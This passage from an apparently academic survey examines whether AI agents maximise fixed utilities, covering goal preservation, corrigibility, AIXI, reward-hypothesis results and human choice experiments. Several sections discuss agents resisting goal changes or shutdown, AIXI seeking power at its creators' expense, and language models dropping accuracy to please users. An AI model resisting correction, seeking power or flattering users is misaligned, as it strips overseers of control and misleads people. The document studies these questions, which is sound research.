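The second step depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Let V₀(s) be how good a state of the world s is by the agent's goal today, and Vₜ(s) how good it is by the agent's goal at time t. An agent that maximises the total of V₀(sₜ) over all future times will protect its current goal. An agent that maximises the total of Vₜ(sₜ) wants each of its later selves to be satisfied, so its best plan is to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as there being at least one paperclip. An agent that looks only one moment ahead is indifferent to whether its goal changes. If two actions each make ten paperclips now, it may pick the one that will also make it want cakes instead.

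In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires any agent to keep its goals. A critic in an online discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants.

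The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They answer that setting oneself up to fail is normally irrational, but not when one gives up the goal itself, because by the time one fails, the goal is no longer one's own. The critic thinks this is mistaken, because the irrationality consists in neglecting the means, which Marian does before any failure.

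The disagreement depends on what it means to have a goal. If wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to be blue whatever one wants later, the critic is right. Southan and colleagues allow for weaker kinds of goal, but they accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. This concession matters more for predicting behaviour than whether the word "irrational" applies. An agent that ranks futures by their number of paperclips will choose 100 over 10, but it is an open question how many agents rank futures this way. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if they are picked at random, but does not guarantee that the agent will preserve them.

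An agent with several final goals complicates the fourth step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set. The same applies to goal preservation. Suppose the chess robot also has the final goal of doing what its owner asks, and the owner asks it to learn checkers. Resisting would protect its chess but frustrate its other goal.

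Designers might deliberately use this gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that give an agent no reason to resist updates. Such a goal must also give the agent no reason to seek changes. The paper tests for this by capping the value of the future in which the goal changes at the value of the future in which it stays the same, then checking whether the best action changes. Suppose a partner will trade only with an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal, so that our paperclip agent expects 150 paperclips if it adopts this goal and 100 if it doesn't. Capping the 150 at 100 removes its reason to change, so the original goal gives it an incentive to tamper. Bostrom's exception about trust is one such case.

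### Why an agent would have a fixed goal at all

Even if the goal-preservation argument is sound, it explains only why an agent that already has a fixed final goal would protect it. Critics object that it gives no reason to expect training or evolution to produce such an agent. In the usual picture, planning, learning and every other ability serve one unchanging goal. The critics asked for an example of natural selection or machine training producing this structure. Humans, the most capable agents we know, don't seem to have it. Their goals change over a lifetime, and they often welcome the change. Later evidence from animals and children also suggests that goals change. A person can use the same planning skill for a career, a holiday or a game of chess without any single goal directing all three.

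One reply is that an agent's goals tend to become stable even if they don't start that way. Suppose the heating robot wants comfort at night and low gas bills by day. It opens the radiator valves every evening and closes them every morning, which wears them out. The night-time robot would better achieve its goal if it could jam the valves open, and the daytime robot if it could jam them shut. Both have a reason to end the alternation, although they disagree about which goal to keep. They might also compromise on a constant temperature, say 19 degrees, and commit to it permanently.

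This argument assumes that the robot can foresee its own changes of mind and act on them, much as the pressure towards coherence depended on an agent noticing its inconsistencies. It also assumes that the two goals conflict. A person who loves music at twenty and gardening at fifty has little reason at either age to oppose the other interest. Not every agent has a reason to turn itself into a maximiser, either. One that stops when a result is good enough may be content to keep choosing that way.

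Other defenders replied that they assume fixed goals mainly because these are easier to analyse, and that much of the worry about AI doesn't depend on them. An agent whose goals keep changing still benefits from money and computing power, whatever it wants next. One defender added that an agent can have large effects on the world only if its actions add up in a consistent direction, so a very influential agent must behave at least somewhat as if it were pursuing one thing. This seems true while a particular project lasts, but it doesn't show that the agent will begin the next project with the same final goal.

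Some participants argued instead that capable learners have reasons to acquire new values. Someone whose only values are "don't steal", "don't kill" and "be nice" will get little help from them in choosing between charities. She might adopt the utilitarian principle of doing the most good overall, notice that it would sometimes tell her to steal, and restrict it to charitable giving. Her old values shape and limit the new one, so on this account an agent protects its existing values while changing its goal system.

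### Learned utility functions

Another reason to expect an agent's goals to change is that nobody knows how to write down a suitable utility function in advance. Suppose a programmer wants a machine to fill the universe with paperclips. If the function takes camera images as its input, the machine can score well by pointing its camera at paperclips, and the function stops working when someone replaces the camera. If the function takes the machine's internal model of the world as its input, the programmer has to know beforehand how a mind far more advanced than any existing system will represent a paperclip, and the function may break whenever the machine reorganises its concepts.

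Some researchers therefore expect advanced agents to learn their utility functions from examples, as neural networks learn to recognise faces. Such a function has the form u_θ(x), where x is the agent's representation of the state of the world and θ is the set of parameters that training has fitted to examples with known utilities. The function can change because new examples alter θ, or because the representation x comes to mean something else while θ stays the same. People could use new examples to correct a misunderstanding after they release the system, but unlucky experiences could also alter θ and shift the agent's values in unintended ways.

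A planner searches for whatever its learned utility function scores highest, and the highest scores may come from strange situations where the function is wrong. Supporters of the proposal hope that such an agent would act incoherently and achieve little. A critic answered that a faulty utility function is still a utility function, so the agent could competently pursue something bizarre. The critic seems right that incoherence isn't guaranteed.

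An agent can also learn a utility function without changing its final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others propose machines that try to find out what people want while acting on their best guess. Suppose a household robot is 95% sure that its owner would like the heating on (utility 1) and thinks there is a 5% chance that this would do serious harm (−100). The expected utility of turning it on is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05, so the robot leaves the heating off and asks. It may turn the heating on once the owner answers, but its final goal of doing what people want stays the same. A system whose training overwrites θ has no such constant goal, unless training happens to produce one.

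### Totschnig on revising a final goal

Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that an agent with a general understanding of the world may well revise its final goal. He calls Omohundro and Bostrom's view "the finality argument" and thinks it wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes. He uses "autonomy" in Kant's sense, so a fully autonomous agent is one that can decide its own goal, and he denies that only humans can be fully autonomous.

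Totschnig first argues that an agent understands its goal through its concepts, so the goal can change when the concepts do. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, he asks whether the bent wires a machine produces are still paperclips once it has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. Specifying the exact alloy and shape only postpones the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be false. An agent told to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning, would have to decide whether to follow the instruction as the people who wrote it understood it or as they would have understood it had they known modern chemistry. Totschnig compares this to disputes about how to read an old constitution.

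Defenders of fixed goals can answer that the goal remains nominally the same, and Bostrom had already noted that an agent with new concepts might translate its old goal into them. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict the translation, so in practice the agent decides what its goal will be. This is a good argument against expecting precise control, but weaker evidence of autonomy in Kant's sense, since an agent may be trying to stay faithful to its original goal and have several defensible ways to do so.

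Totschnig's second argument, about validity, is that a general intelligence would understand that goals get their force from values, so it would drop a goal that its own values didn't support. He considers four theories of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects the agent to change its original goal under each. But an agent could know that people ask for reasons behind goals without being moved to ask for one itself. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in defending the orthogonality thesis. He says that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be excellent at planning and still be unable to grasp them fully. Totschnig's argument, which he calls "incontrovertible", therefore shows at most that some intelligent agents would revise their goals for this reason.

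He concludes that both the fear of a paperclip-making superintelligence and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under control are unfounded. The first conclusion goes too far, because an agent that gives up paperclips could adopt another goal that is just as dangerous to people.

### Stable utilities as a premise

Formal work on what advanced agents will seek often assumes that their goals stay fixed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that move through a tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. He assumes that each agent maximises expected utility and is certain its utilities won't change, and he picks its utility function at random under conditions that favour no particular outcome. In the simplest of his four senses of power, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every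 lottery over outcomes that it could from the other position, and at least one more. He proves that a random agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the one with more power in this sense.

The proof relies on the assumption that the agent's utilities are stable. This assumption lets the agent value a position by the best lottery available there, since it can trust its later self to choose that lottery. Suppose one position leads only to outcome A, worth 0.6, and another lets the agent choose among A, B (0.9) and C (0). With stable utilities, the second position is worth 0.9. But suppose there is a probability q that the agent's goal changes before it chooses and its later self picks C. The second position is then worth 0.9 × (1 − q), which is less than 0.6 if q is above one third. An agent that thinks such a change is that likely may prefer to have fewer options.

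Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that optimisation will remove every other kind of agent. His model also assumes stable utilities, which is a standard simplification for studying power. But the model is not suitable evidence that goals stay fixed, because no agent in it can change its goals.

### Evidence that could tell the two apart

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent's goals are fixed. An agent with one fixed goal will change its plans whenever it learns something useful, and its behaviour may vary more than that of an agent whose goals can shift but which meets nothing that prompts a shift. A language model that does whatever its latest user asks could have a single fixed goal of following instructions, or a new goal in each conversation.

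*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes checking whether an AI system keeps its objectives when a conversation draws it away from them. The paper claims that language models tend to rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. In its example, a user says that vaccines cause autism, and a model that is supposed to give accurate information replies that there are debates. The model's goal may have changed, or it may always have put pleasing the user above accuracy. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by estimating how the model trades accuracy against pleasantness before and after a long conversation, using questions about which the conversation gave it no new information. If the model's goals are fixed, the trade-off should be the same both times.

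The same comparison would work across months of further learning. A researcher could also give the agent false information about the consequences of its actions, watch its choices change, and then correct the information. If the agent's final goal is fixed and it believes the correction, it should go back to its original choices.

A more direct test is to offer an agent something in exchange for changing its goal. The paperclip agent should refuse 80 paperclips and accept 100, and its threshold should change if it learns that its later self would make 30 paperclips instead of 10. Language models sometimes say they would resist changes to their values, but we can't tell from the statement alone whether it results from this kind of calculation. Values may also survive further training only because the training was too weak to change them. If researchers could find the part of a network that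 ranks outcomes, they could check whether it keeps ranking the same outcomes highest as the network learns new concepts.

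## Formal models of intelligence as reward maximisation, prediction and limited search

An agent can have consistent, stable preferences and still be bad at satisfying them. A chess beginner may want to win as steadily as a grandmaster does. The best-known attempt to mathematically define the ability the beginner lacks treats it as skill at collecting reward.

### Scoring an agent over all computable environments

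In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from the verbal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they described an agent that sends actions to an environment, which responds to each one with an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good the agent's situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what earns reward. This agent receives its reward as an input while it acts, whereas a trained network may never receive the numbers used to train it as input.

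In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, so an agent that notices the bias will do much better than one that doesn't.

Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps V finite and spares them from choosing a rate at which later rewards count for less. The agent's universal intelligence is then

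Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program (weight 1/8) and one with a 5-bit program (weight 1/32). A specialist with an expected reward of 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second scores 0.1/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.041. A generalist with expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.5/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.069. For similar reasons, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

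Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. They accept that this principle will sometimes mislead an agent. In one of their stories, a stranger pays a player $10 each time the player says "yes", but will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player who has learned the pattern says "yes" again and dies, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed it may survive.

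*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because it can reverse a ranking. In a programming language that described each of the two environments above in 3 bits, the specialist would score 0.125 and the generalist 0.0875. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a difference of 10 bits would change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

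Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. No general procedure can determine which shorter programs eventually produce the same description and which run forever. A practical test therefore has to approximate the score, as Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### AIXI, with reward and without

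AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its environment, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. After each observation, it reduces the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation badly. It then uses the weighted mixture of hypotheses to calculate the expected total reward of every policy it could follow from that point on, and follows the policy with the highest total.

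In the coin game, suppose that AIXI starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, that the coins are fair and that they always land heads. Two heads then come up three times in a row. The chance of this is (1/4)³ = 1/64 if the coins are fair and 1 if they always land heads, so AIXI now gives odds of 64 to 1 that they always land heads, and it guesses two heads.

AIXI maximises expected reward under its starting mixture. This is the same sum as Υ, apart from technical differences in which environments count, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. This makes AIXI a useful ideal, but its score is no evidence that intelligent agents are reward maximisers, because Υ defines intelligence as the ability to collect reward. Υ also ignores how an agent works inside, so a high score could support only the claim that the agent behaves as if it were maximising reward.

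Like K, AIXI is uncomputable. Another difficulty is that some of its hypotheses are programs that predict a few observations and then run forever without predicting the next, and no algorithm can pick out these programs in advance. When Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's reward with general utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they had to decide how to treat such programs. They wanted a wider class of agents partly because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards it was given.

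Their agent has a utility function that assigns a number to every history of actions and observations, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the same mixture. The function must be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at time t. There is no best time to press, because waiting one more step always increases the utility, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

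When a program stops making predictions, this might mean that the agent dies at that point, or only that the hypothesis is incomplete. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the predictions end before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by one half at the first step, one quarter at the second, and so on. If the end of the predictions means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes that it will get the lowest possible reward of 1 from then on, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on a rule for handling ignorance as well as on its utility function and hypotheses.

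### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (where systems learn from reward), proposed in 2004 that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward number. On one reading, this reward hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that any policy is the best one if the reward is +1 for doing what that policy would do and −1 for anything else. Shah's utility function fits any behaviour in much the same way.

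The hypothesis is a stronger claim if the reward must be Markov, meaning that it may depend only on the latest observation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. For example, suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms (the states) and sets the lamp in each to red or blue (the actions). Its owner wants the lamps to differ but doesn't mind which is which.

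Suppose the robot earns a for setting the first lamp to red and b for setting it to blue, and c for setting the second lamp to red and d for setting it to blue. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c per round. The two unacceptable ones, which make both lamps the same colour, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair of policies adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

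The problem goes away if the robot's observation in each room includes the colour of the other lamp, because its designers can then give it a reward of 1 whenever the colours differ. A utility function over whole histories can express the goal without this change. The lamp task therefore shows a limit of Markov rewards, but it is not evidence against utility maximisation.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which a goal has a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give such a goal a utility function u, and one could define the reward for each step as the resulting change in u. But calculating that change may require remembering the entire history. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy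 a fifth axiom, which concerns what happens when the same first step t comes before two different futures. The first step must multiply the difference in utility between the futures by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The utility of step t followed by future h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The lamp task violates this axiom because the first step can reverse a preference. After red in the first room, blue is better in the second, and after blue, red is better.

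A more serious problem for utility maximisation is that some goals violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a goal limits some expected quantity. Suppose a delivery firm wants the fastest route on which it expects at most one accident a year. It expects 1.6 accidents on the fast route and 0.8 on the slow one, so it prefers the slow route. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the firm will stay closed all year, whichever route it picks. The expected numbers fall to 0.8 and 0.4, both within the limit, so the firm now prefers the fast route, which violates the independence axiom.

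A heating robot that refused even the smallest extra risk from carbon monoxide, however much warmth it gained, would violate continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express goals with several objectives, goals that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to get home.

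### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. For example, they argued that to maximise cleanliness well, a kitchen robot would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go and even encourage children to make less mess.

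Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the children. He thinks people would have to supply constraints in advance, because he finds it absurd to hope that a robot will learn not to kill by trial and error. This is a strong objection to relying on a single simple reward to specify what people want. But it doesn't refute the claim about abilities, because getting rid of the children would also require perception, memory and knowledge of people.

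Glukhov also argues from economics. Typical innovators can expect little or no reward, and criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they would in legal work, yet people still innovate and commit crimes. These cases count against the idea that people maximise their income. A defender of maximisation can add other rewards, such as personal fulfilment or the pleasures and pains that evolution gave us. Glukhov replies that it then seems impossible to identify what people are maximising, or how they know that they are doing so. The reply is fair unless someone can measure the added rewards separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

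### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent as a predictor that acts to make some of its predictions come true. When the agent observes something, it updates its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Exact Bayesian updating would require summing over every possible state, so the agent instead looks for the belief within a simpler family that minimises its variational free energy. Free energy falls as the belief gets closer to the exact Bayesian answer, and it is never lower than the surprise of the observation, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave that observation.

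To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal distribution g, which gives higher probabilities to the observations it wants. It scores each policy by how surprising the resulting observations would be if g were a forecast, subtracts the information it expects to gain about the hidden state, and picks a policy with a low score.

Suppose the heating robot's goal distribution g assigns 90% to a warm house in the morning and 10% to a cold one. The surprise is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 for a warm house and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 for a cold one. Suppose also that low heat gives a 70% chance of a warm house and high heat gives a 96% chance. The expected surprise is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76 for low heat and about 0.19 for high heat, so the robot chooses high heat if both settings are equally informative. An expected utility maximiser with utility ln g would make the same choice. Conversely, Levine notes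 that any bounded utility function over observations equals ln g for some goal distribution g, plus a constant.

The two accounts differ in the information term. A maximiser with utility ln g values information only if it expects to make better choices with it. Suppose the owner will scrap the robot tomorrow, and tonight the robot can run a test that shows whether its thermometer is faulty. The maximiser gains nothing from the test, because it has no choices left to improve. The active predictor still gives the test some value. Levine describes this as a substitute that takes less computation than planning how to use information. The size of this value depends on what the robot already believes, since a test can't inform a robot that knows the answer. A fixed utility function over outcomes therefore can't, in general, reproduce it.

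Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room where it can predict everything. The standard answer is that surprise depends on the goal distribution g, which may give darkness a low probability, and that a dark room offers little information. This answers the objection, but active inference then has to explain where g comes from, just as utility theory has to explain where u comes from.

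### A predictor tuned by reward

Language models begin as predictors. Developers often tune them with a reward while penalising departures from the original model, and simple mathematics gives the ideal result. If the original model gives action a the probability π₀(a), and the action earns reward r(a), the tuned model's probability for it is proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where a larger β makes departures from the original more costly.

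Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The first answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.639 gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

We can describe the tuned model as a maximiser because, of all possible policies, it has the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty. The penalty is β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The tuned model has an expected reward of 0.451 and a penalty of 0.204, for a total of 0.247. The original model has an expected reward of 0.1 and no penalty. A model that always gave the second answer would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.151, for a total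 of −0.151.

We can also describe it as a predictor. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are then a forecast of which answer the original model will give. If someone reports that the answer was good, and this report is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after the second answer as after the first, Bayes's rule changes the odds in favour of the first answer from 9:1 to 9:7.4. The second answer's probability is again 0.45.

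Both descriptions predict the same answers, but the quantity the tuned model maximises is not an expected utility over answers. An expected utility maximiser never ranks a random mixture of two answers above both of them, yet here the mixture scores higher than either answer alone. As β falls, the model looks more like an ordinary reward maximiser, and at β = 0.1 it gives the second answer more than 99.9% of the time.

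An observer can't tell from the answers alone how much prediction and reward each contributed, because an untuned model that had learned from its training text to give the second answer 45% of the time would behave identically. A researcher could separate the two by examining the original model, or by changing the reward and tuning that model again. The formula describes ideal tuning, but a real network may learn something other than its reward.

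### Choosing with limited computation

Ideal maximisers need unlimited computation, which Levine calls a serious drawback. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, proposed that people usually set a standard, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing.

Theories of resource-rational choice keep maximisation but account for the resources used in thinking and searching. Under these theories, an agent should use the decision method that gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the value of the resources the method uses.

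The two approaches can recommend the same behaviour. Suppose a flat-hunter sees flats whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each viewing costs 0.02. If she can already have a flat worth s, one more viewing improves on it by (1 − s)²/2 on average, which equals the cost when s is 0.8. Her best plan is therefore to take the first flat worth at least 0.8. On average she will view five flats and end up with one worth 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after costs. The best of 100 flats would be worth about 0.99, but viewing them all would cost 2.

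An experimenter could tell the approaches apart by changing the cost of each viewing. If viewings cost 0.08 each, a resource-rational flat-hunter would lower her standard to 0.6, while a satisficer with a fixed standard would keep looking for a flat worth at least 0.8. Simon allowed standards to fall during a long, unsuccessful search, so the experimenter would have to change the cost before the search starts and look at the first few choices.

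Resource-rational choice has its own difficulty, because finding the best method of thinking also takes thought. In practice, evolution, learning or a designer has to do much of this work in advance, and the resulting method will often be only roughly right.

### The frame problem and approximate search

Heylighen argues that limits on computation make it impossible to maximise any realistic utility function. In chess, about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns give 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, which he says is more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model writing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could produce 10,000^500 = 10^2000 different texts, and in the physical world there is no limit to what could happen next.

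He calls this the frame problem, a term from classical AI. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, hurricanes and sunspots. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but adds a risk of rust.

No agent can check this many futures, but a maximiser doesn't always need to. If the utility of a 500-word text is the number of times it contains the word "paperclip", the best of the 10^2000 texts is obviously 500 repetitions of that word. If each word has its own score in each position, finding the best text takes 10,000 × 500 = 5 million comparisons. The search becomes hard when utility depends on how well many distant parts of the text fit together, as the quality of an argument does. Most realistic goals are probably like this, so Heylighen is right that an agent can seldom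 find the exact optimum.

Defenders of utility maximisation can reply that a maximiser may search approximately. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are, which is enough to beat the best human players. Heylighen says that such shortcuts usually depend on knowledge of a particular kind of problem. The most general shortcut, hill-climbing, moves step by step towards better options, so it needs some way to judge whether each step is an improvement. On his account, language models avoid the problem because they have learned which continuations are relevant.

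But a system can use learned relevance together with a utility function. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 texts and a second program keeps the one with the highest utility. The chance that at least one of them is in the top 1%, by utility, of what the model tends to write is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. This chance doesn't depend on how many texts are possible.

Such a system fits part of Heylighen's view. It uses its utility function only to choose among texts that the model proposes, so we can't predict its behaviour from the utility function alone. But Heylighen concludes that the frame problem rules out instrumental convergence. This doesn't follow, because an agent can notice that being switched off is an obstacle without having a complete list of obstacles.

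### Why versatile agents need a model of the world

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently versatile agent needs knowledge of how its actions affect the world, even if its learned policy simply reacts to what it observes. The agent in their proof is given a goal and can see the full state of its environment. Each goal is a simple target, such as reaching a certain state, or a sequence of such targets. If the agent comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a wide enough range of these goals, anyone who knows its policy can work out approximately how likely each action is to lead to each new state.

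As a simplified example, suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push 100 times and let it choose at the start whether its goal is for the door to open more than k times or at most k times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. As we raise k, it therefore switches from the first goal to the second at around k = 70, which lets us estimate the probability as 0.7 without looking inside the robot. According to Levine, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n steps, even for agents that usually fail. A hundred times as many pushes would therefore cut the error to about a tenth.

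The original theorem assumes that the agent doesn't act randomly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) limits the theorem by proving that a suboptimal agent can't guarantee a given success rate on every goal. Good performance on a suitable set of goals guarantees an accurate model only of the parts of the world that those goals test.

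The word "contain" can also mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem shows that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct its environment, but the agent may have no separate simulator and may never compare possible futures before it acts.

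This is evidence against treating a versatile policy as a set of habits with no knowledge behind them. It doesn't show that the agent has a utility function, because the proof assumes that the agent is good at reaching goals that someone else supplies, and such an agent needs no preferences between those goals.

An observer also has to know what the agent values before inferring its model. Levine illustrates an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Suppose each patient has one of two conditions, treatment A can cure only the first, and treatment B can cure only the second. The agent switches from B to A when the chance of the first condition reaches 60%. If it values all cures equally, it must believe that B's success rate against the second condition is 1.5 times A's against the first, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. If it values a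 cure by B only half as much, because of side effects, it must believe that B's success rate is three times A's.

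## Experiments on how people and animals choose

Economists and psychologists have tested expected utility theory on people since the 1950s. Biologists later ran similar tests on birds, insects and even a single-celled organism. In most of these experiments, researchers offer a subject a few options, record its choices, and check whether they are consistent in the way the theory requires.

### The Allais paradox

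In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais designed two choices, each between a pair of gambles:

| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | 100% | – |
| 1B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2A | – | 11% | 89% |
| 2B | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, since they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose 2B over 2A, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million.

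No utility function over money fits both choices. Writing u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three amounts, choosing 1A implies that

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0). Choosing 2B implies that

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the opposite.

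Each gamble can be treated as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever gamble you choose, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. In both pairs, the other eleven tickets all pay $1 million in the A gamble, while in the B gamble ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Under the independence axiom, the 89 shared tickets shouldn't affect the choice, but for many people they do.

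The contradiction depends on treating "nothing" as the same outcome in both choices. Suppose u(5) = 1, u(1) = 0.9 and u(0) = 0, but winning nothing after turning down a certain million is so painful that it has a utility of −1. Then 1A is worth 0.9 and 1B 0.891, while 2A is worth 0.099 and 2B 0.1, so the common choices, 1A and 2B, both maximise expected utility. But as Shah pointed out, the more finely a theorist divides outcomes, the less behaviour the theory rules out.

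The philosopher Isaac Levi blamed a different axiom. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains that Levi's theory lets an agent's probabilities and utilities be indeterminate, so the agent can't compare every pair of options. The theory can therefore allow the Allais choices without violating independence. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to $5 million and 0 to nothing, but can only say that the utility of $1 million is between 0.85 and 0.95. The A gambles are better if that utility is above about 0.91, and the B gambles are better if it is lower. She therefore has no settled preference in either pair, and can choose 1A because it is safe and 2B because its prize is bigger.

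Helzner points out that we can't tell from choices between pairs of options which assumption has failed. This matters little for whether people are utility maximisers, since a single utility function over money can't describe the choices in either case. The pattern seems robust. Studies have found it using hypothetical or small payoffs rather than real millions, and Helzner notes that a large replication in 2020 confirmed it and related results.

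### Almost 10,000 choices between gambles

Allais picked his gambles to expose a failure of expected utility theory, so we can't use them to estimate how often the theory fails in general. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. Each participant chose five times between the gambles in a given pair, and the researchers then averaged the results over participants (*choices13k* documentation, GitHub).

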